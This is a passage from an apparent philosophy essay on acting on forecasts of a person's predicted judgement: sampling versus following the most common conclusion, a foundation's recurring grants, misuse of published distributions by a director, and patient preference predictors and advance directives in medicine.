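Many people feel that a random draw is the wrong way to settle anything irreversible. Horne finds it sensible to toss a coin to choose between boxes of cereal, but too casual to toss one to choose between lives. A defender of sampling could answer that the person's own reflection would also have been a kind of lottery with the same chances, so the machine adds no arbitrariness.

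I do not think that reply settles the matter. A person who reflects can notice that the arguments are nearly balanced and may look for a safer option, but a machine that receives only "C" cannot. If every remaining option is irreversible and further thought would not show which is better, a random draw is defensible, and may be more honest than following a lead so small that the predictor could easily have got it wrong.

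### Returning the same answer every time

Someone who follows the mode, the most common conclusion across runs, gives identical answers to identical questions. People can plan around those answers, and nobody wonders whether another applicant was luckier. When 95% of a person's runs agree, this consistency reflects what that person thinks.

Choosing the mode can turn a narrow lead into permanent exclusion for the other options. Suppose the bequest pays for a foundation that awards one grant a year according to the person's predicted judgement. A school, a clinic and a theatre apply every year, and the person's runs favour them in the usual proportions of 42%, 38% and 20%. If the foundation follows the mode, the school wins every year. If it draws a fresh sample each year, the clinic has a 99% chance of winning at least once in ten years, and the theatre has an 89% chance.

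The clinic's four-point deficit is weak grounds for excluding it, because a small forecasting error or a slight change in the setup weights would have put it first. One arbitrary decision costs the clinic a single grant, but the same decision repeated for a decade may force it to close. If other foundations use the same predictor similarly, the clinic may have nowhere else to apply, even though each foundation could defend its own decision.

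Sampling may violate the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, since two clinics with equally good applications could get different results. One can reply that both had the same chance, which is the most anyone can offer when there is only one grant. The principle has more force when there is enough for everyone. If a machine decides who may visit a patient, two equally close friends should both get in, and drawing lots between them would be perverse.

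The foundation could also avoid choosing between a draw and a permanent winner by publishing a ten-year timetable that gives four grants to the school, four to the clinic and two to the theatre. This is predictable, roughly follows the person's divided judgement and excludes nobody. It requires knowing the full distribution of conclusions, and it works only because the grants recur, since an irreversible decision cannot be divided this way.

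### Who acts on a published distribution

If the owner publishes the full distribution instead of reporting only "A", the returning traveller has the information they need to challenge the setup weights or the way somebody sorted the answers.

But somebody still has to act on the distribution, and they can use any conclusion with an appreciable probability as an excuse for doing what they already wanted. Suppose the foundation's director has always wanted to support the theatre. If the predictor had given only the most likely conclusion, the director would have had to overrule it openly. Given the full distribution, they can point out that the founder would have chosen the theatre in one run out of five, and present their own preference as respect for the founder's complexity.

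Horne's trustee also has wide discretion, but the trustee is an ideal version of the person, whom the person would have chosen. The director is someone else, with their own interests. To limit the director's power, the founder could set a rule for turning probabilities into grants before anyone sees the forecasts, and require the director to give written reasons for any departure from it. Applicants would also need a body they could appeal to.

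Disclosing the predicted conclusions can also hurt the person they are about. A father may love both his children and still have a predicted 10% chance of concluding, after long reflection, that one of them should inherit nothing. If his family reads this in a report, it can damage his relationship with them, even though he never reached that conclusion and probably never would. The person should therefore decide who sees the distribution. An independent auditor could check it without showing it to the family.

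### Patients who cannot decide

Medicine already faces decisions of this kind. Suppose an unconscious woman can survive only on a ventilator, and will probably be severely disabled if she recovers. A relative or doctor who decides for her is often expected to choose what she would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. Families may not know what she would have chosen, so bioethicists have discussed an algorithm that would predict it, called a "patient preference predictor". One version would learn from the choices of people who resemble her, and a more personal one would learn from her own letters, records and earlier decisions.

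One objection to predicting a patient's choice from similar people is that even a correct forecast may not be based on her reasons. She might refuse treatment for religious reasons, while the algorithm predicts her refusal from her age and postcode. Her own words would contain some of her reasons, and would probably also improve the forecast more than demographic details, as people's own accounts did in the interview study described earlier.

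Suppose the predictor gives each of 1,000 similar patients a 60% chance of wanting treatment. It may do so only because it cannot distinguish the 600 who would always accept from the 400 who would always refuse. If doctors follow the most likely answer, they treat everyone, including 400 patients against their wishes. If they instead draw a random answer for each patient at those odds, they will on average treat 240 people who would have refused and withhold treatment from 240 who wanted it and will die without it. Sampling therefore makes 480 mistakes on average, 80 more than treating everyone.

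That is a strong reason not to draw lots here, even for someone who has no objection to randomness. The patients have wishes, and the doctors' task is to find out what they are. The right response to a forecast of 60% is to talk to the family and read whatever the patient wrote.

The figure could instead reflect chance, if each of the 1,000 patients would accept treatment on some days and refuse it on others. Such a patient has no settled preference, so neither the predictor nor her relatives and doctors could discover one. The predictor can still help by showing that she was undecided, so that nobody presents either choice as what she really wanted.

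Her answer may also depend on when somebody asks. While healthy, she might dread disability and refuse the ventilator, but after a year of living with a disability she might be glad to be alive. Both selves are informed, but the second knows from experience what the first can only imagine, which is some reason to listen to the second. But the second self will exist only if the doctors treat her, so deferring to that self would nearly always favour treatment, even for a woman who had thought hard and refused.

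If the patient's wishes are divided, doctors can sometimes treat her for a limited period and then reconsider. This keeps both choices open, as the loan does for the bequest. When the period ends, somebody must weigh the two possible mistakes. If wrongly ending treatment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the doctors should continue unless the probability that she would refuse exceeds 75%. An accurate forecast supplies that probability, but not how much worse one mistake is than the other. That judgment should come from her if possible.

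An advance directive, a document in which a person states their wishes before they fall ill, shows what real authorisation adds. If the woman's opinion varied, her directive is in effect a single sample of it, taken the afternoon she signed it. A predictor might describe her range of opinions more accurately, but most of us would still give the directive more weight, because she made that decision and let it stand when she could have changed it.

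People could also use such a document to authorise a predictor. While healthy, the woman could say whether her doctors may use one, which of her records it may use, who should see the result, and what to do if its predictions are evenly split. She could name a relative to decide in that case, and say how much worse she thinks it would be to end treatment wrongly than to continue it wrongly. Her answers may themselves depend on the form's wording, so someone should ask her again a few months later in different words. If she gives the same instructions both times, her doctors have good reason to follow them. If her instructions differ, or if she never filled in a form, the people who decide on her behalf should treat the forecast as evidence and remain accountable for the decision.
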